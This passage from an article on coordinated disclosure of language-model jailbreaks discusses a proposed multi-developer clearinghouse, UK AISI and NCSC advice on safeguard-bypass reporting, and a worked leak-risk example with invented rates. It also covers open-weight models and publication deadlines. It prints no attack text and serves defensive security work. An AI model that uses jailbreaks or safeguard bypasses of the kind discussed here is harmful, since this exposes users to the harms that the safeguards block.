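| Gray Swan's 2025 contest | The sponsors | Each developer for its own and open-weight models; the two governments for all | The organizers and their partners |

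Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse for dangerous jailbreaks that affect several developers. Its role would be closest to CERT/CC's. It would check researchers' identities, grade each jailbreak by a common standard, and tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. Participating developers would fund the rewards. The clearinghouse would also publish how often jailbreaks occurred and how long each developer took to fix them.

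Gleave's nonprofit, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and governments, so a clearinghouse might give it work. That is a reason for someone else to choose the clearinghouse's graders, but it does not weaken the case for having a clearinghouse. Funding from developers would also create a conflict of interest. Fixed annual contributions would help, because a developer could not save money by persuading the clearinghouse to reject a particular report.

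### The UK's advice on disclosure programs

In September 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre published advice on programs for reporting jailbreaks, which they call safeguard bypasses. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* considers how far cybersecurity methods can help. The advice draws partly on AISI's experience judging an earlier Gray Swan contest.

The two agencies broadly welcomed public programs but warned that checking the reports could take a lot of work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they recommended a clear scope, an internal review before launch, and reports that are easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identification numbers. A shared number would be especially useful for a flaw in several models, because developers could tell they were discussing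 the same attack without resending its text.

Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that a developer should also have a mature security process before it invites such reports, or it may handle them badly. This matters even more when several companies receive a report of the same attack, because one careless recipient could leak it and endanger the others' users.

The agencies left open how to handle attacks that transfer between models and programs, and how public the programs should be. A program can partly address these questions by accepting reports from anyone but sharing the working attack only with a few people who can check or repair the flaw. A researcher without a security background could then report a serious problem without the program publishing dangerous instructions.

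### When sharing an attack makes things worse

The main argument for telling every affected developer quickly is that somebody else may find the same attack. A participant in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), an Openwall mailing-list discussion about software, warns that an attacker may find the flaw and use it while everyone else keeps it secret. The argument applies at least as well to jailbreaks built from simple, public techniques.

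But each extra recipient could leak the attack. In a hypothetical example, attackers have a 1% chance each day of finding the attack independently, and each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it before a fix. A developer that is warned either can fix it in 10 days or can't fix it within 90. A developer that isn't warned stays vulnerable for all 90 days.

The chance that attackers get it while the model is vulnerable is

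1 − 0.99^(days vulnerable + number of recipients)

| Who receives the attack | Fix takes 10 days | No fix within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 60% for the developers not told | 60% |
| Five affected developers | 14% | 62% |
| Fifty organizations | 45% | 76% |

If a fix is available, telling all five affected developers is much safer than telling only one. Sending the full attack to another 45 organizations removes most of that benefit. If nobody can fix the flaw, sharing it only adds to the danger in this example. The leak rate is invented. A leak would become more likely if recipients had to keep the secret for longer, which would make wide sharing look worse in the last column.

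Developers can sometimes reduce the danger without fixing the model. For example, each developer can make its agents ask the user before sending mail to a new address. Dziemian and colleagues recommend safeguards like this outside the model because the attacks they found seem to exploit weaknesses common to many models. Even when no such safeguard exists, a developer can still watch for the attack, switch off a feature or delay a release.

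Affected developers should usually get the technical details even before they know how to fix the flaw. Others can first get a short notice that names the affected products and the kind of harm. FLARE-AI's design allows this by giving developers full details and public databases only what is safe to publish. Anthropic's draft severity scale could help decide whom to warn first, because it allows a higher rating for a jailbreak that has no near-term fix.

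Developers of hosted models don't need to wait for each other before fixing a shared flaw. A software patch can help attackers work out the vulnerability it fixes, so companies that share a vulnerability may have reason to release their patches together. A change to a hosted model's safeguards reveals much less, because outsiders cannot inspect the code.

Open-weight models are harder to protect because their developer can release a safer version but cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded. Gray Swan published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen and did not transfer to any closed model. This gave researchers useful examples without endangering closed models, but it gave people running Qwen less protection.

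Publication is hardest to schedule when one developer is much slower than the rest. For flaws in applications, 0DIN gives a developer it has successfully contacted up to 120 days before publishing. For flaws in models, it waits until it decides the attack no longer materially affects mainstream models, which could take years. A fixed deadline would put more pressure on a slow developer, but publishing a working biology jailbreak when the deadline passes could harm people who had no part in the delay.

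When the deadline passes, a coordinator could instead name any developer that has not fixed the flaw, while keeping the prompt secret. This would put some pressure on that developer to act.
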